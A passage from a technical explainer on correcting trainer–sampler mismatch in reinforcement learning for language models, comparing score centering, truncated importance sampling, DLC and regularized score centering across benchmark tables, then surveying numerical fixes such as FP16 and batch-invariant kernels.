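Score centering did worse alone than in combination with token ratios when the sampler was stale. Li, Zhou and Lan investigated why by separating the two kinds of mismatch. They ran the trainer's software a second time with the sampler's older parameters, which gives a third probability for each token. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for this probability. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical error}}.$$

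The numerical error of a quantized sampler stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training, while the policy lag of a stale sampler grew a hundredfold because every update moved the trainer further from the sampler's old parameters.

Centering doesn't slow this growth. Suppose a bad token still has a probability of 0.1 under the stale sampler, but training has lowered it to 0.01 under the trainer. A token ratio would multiply each sample of this token by 0.1, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. Score centering keeps each sample at full weight, so the token's probability continues to fall and the lag grows. Li and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Under score centering, the lag was larger for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones, while under importance sampling it was about the same for both groups.

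The table shows their results on Countdown puzzles after 40 steps. The stale sampler kept its initial parameters unless the method refreshed them.

| Method | Quantized, 0.6 billion parameters | Stale, 0.6 billion | Stale, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2% | 8.2% | 33.4% |
| On-policy training | 46.5% | 46.5% | 57.6% |
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% | – |
| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% | 0.5% |
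| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| TIS with score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | – |
| TIS with refreshed sampler | – | – | 36.6% |
| DLC | – | 31.7% | 51.9% |

Li and colleagues propose the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), which applies PPO's clipped ratio to the policy lag and score centering to the numerical error. DLC also copies the trainer's parameters to the sampler when the effective sample size $1/\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$, where $\rho = p/p_{\text{old}}$, falls below one half. The effective sample size is 1 when all the ratios are equal and decreases as they become more uneven.

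With the smaller model, DLC did no better than TIS with score centering. Its lead with the larger model seems to depend on refreshing the sampler, which it did once in each of three runs. Without that step, two of the three runs fell below the accuracy of the untrained model. The KL divergence measured on the sampler's text, which is the usual warning sign, stayed normal in these runs. The trainer had moved toward tokens that the old sampler almost never chose, so the change was visible only in the trainer's own responses.

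The experiments also explain why PPO worked with a stale sampler in Marek and Ryabinin's tests but collapsed in Li and colleagues'. Marek and Ryabinin divided by the probability the sampler had recorded, so the clipped ratio included the lag. Li and colleagues divided by the trainer's probability just before each batch, which left the lag out of the ratio. Two PPO implementations can therefore behave very differently with old samples.

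### Score centering in longer tasks

Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, found further problems when training agents and using longer responses. One concerns the 128-token approximation. They replaced it with extra tokens drawn at random from the sampler's distribution at each position, which makes the estimate of $\bar s$ noisier but unbiased. Every version with random draws had better final test results than the 128-token version, on Countdown and on mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model.

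This conflicts with Marek and Ryabinin's finding that even 32 tokens were enough. One possible reason is that the approximation uses the trainer's probabilities for all the tokens it doesn't store, which works less well once the trainer differs a lot from the sampler. The mathematics comparison used one run per setting, so it isn't conclusive.

Even with an exact center, the signal still measures how good a token is when the sampler, rather than the current trainer, finishes the response. In Crafter, a survival game, gathering a resource is useful only if the policy can use it later. An old sampler may waste the resource, which makes gathering it look worthless even if the current trainer would use it well.

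To keep the trainer close to the sampler, Bai and colleagues use regularized score centering (RSC), which adds a penalty of $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q)$ at each prefix, with $\beta$ at 0.01 in most experiments. The formula resembles the usual RLHF penalty, but it compares $\pi_\theta$ with the policy $q$ that generated the data instead of the frozen reference model, so the target changes whenever the sampler is refreshed.

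The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model, trained three times on each of six interactive tasks, with the sampler refreshed every 64 updates. The table gives the final test results. The RSC results are for the version that also caps token ratios.

| Task | Token ratios with PPO clipping | Score centering | Score centering with TIS | RSC with TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 74.8 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 74.8 |
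| TextWorld Cooking | 99.7 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 99.95 |
| AppWorld | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| BabyAI | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| Crafter | 9.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Craftax | 4.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The penalty clearly helps score centering on BabyAI, Crafter and Craftax. On AppWorld, its 1.8-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs. The older combination of token ratios and PPO clipping matches RSC on WebShop and does better than plain score centering on every task except AppWorld. Score centering alone is therefore a poor choice for agents with stale samplers.

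A test on software engineering suggests that the learning rate also matters. Each result below is the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, from a single training run.

| Learning rate | TIS | Score centering | Score centering with TIS | RSC | RSC with TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 52.3% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 54.8% |
| 0.000002 | 51.5% | 21.1% | 36.0% | 47.9% | 54.5% |

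At the higher learning rate, the penalty prevented most of the loss in performance from score centering. But every method did better at the lower learning rate, where the penalty helped in one version and hurt in the other. Smaller steps may have much the same effect as the penalty, since they also keep the trainer closer to the sampler.

### Reducing the mismatch directly

The alternative to correcting the gradient is to make the two programs agree, and one simple way is to change the number format. Models usually train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of sizes but keeps few digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but it rounds to steps one-eighth as large and covers a smaller range. Marek and Ryabinin cite work from 2025 which found that using FP16 in both programs greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

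Li and colleagues list several other fixes. Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many responses it processes at once. MiniMax computes the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities, in 32-bit precision. For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can route each token through the same parts of the network as the sampler did. Developers who quantize the sampler can quantize the trainer in the same way, so that both make similar errors.

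These measures reduce bias without reweighting any samples, so they don't add variance to the gradient. But batch-invariant software takes considerable work to write, and it runs more slowly because it uses the GPUs less efficiently. It is also unclear how close the match needs to be. Marek and Ryabinin cite one project from 2026 in which 8-bit sampling was stable with only token ratios, and another, at Microsoft, in which training diverged despite a 16-bit sampler and efforts to reduce the mismatch.

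More accurate arithmetic does not reduce staleness. The only direct remedy is to update the sampler more often, and when a single task takes hours, the parameters can change many times before the response is complete.
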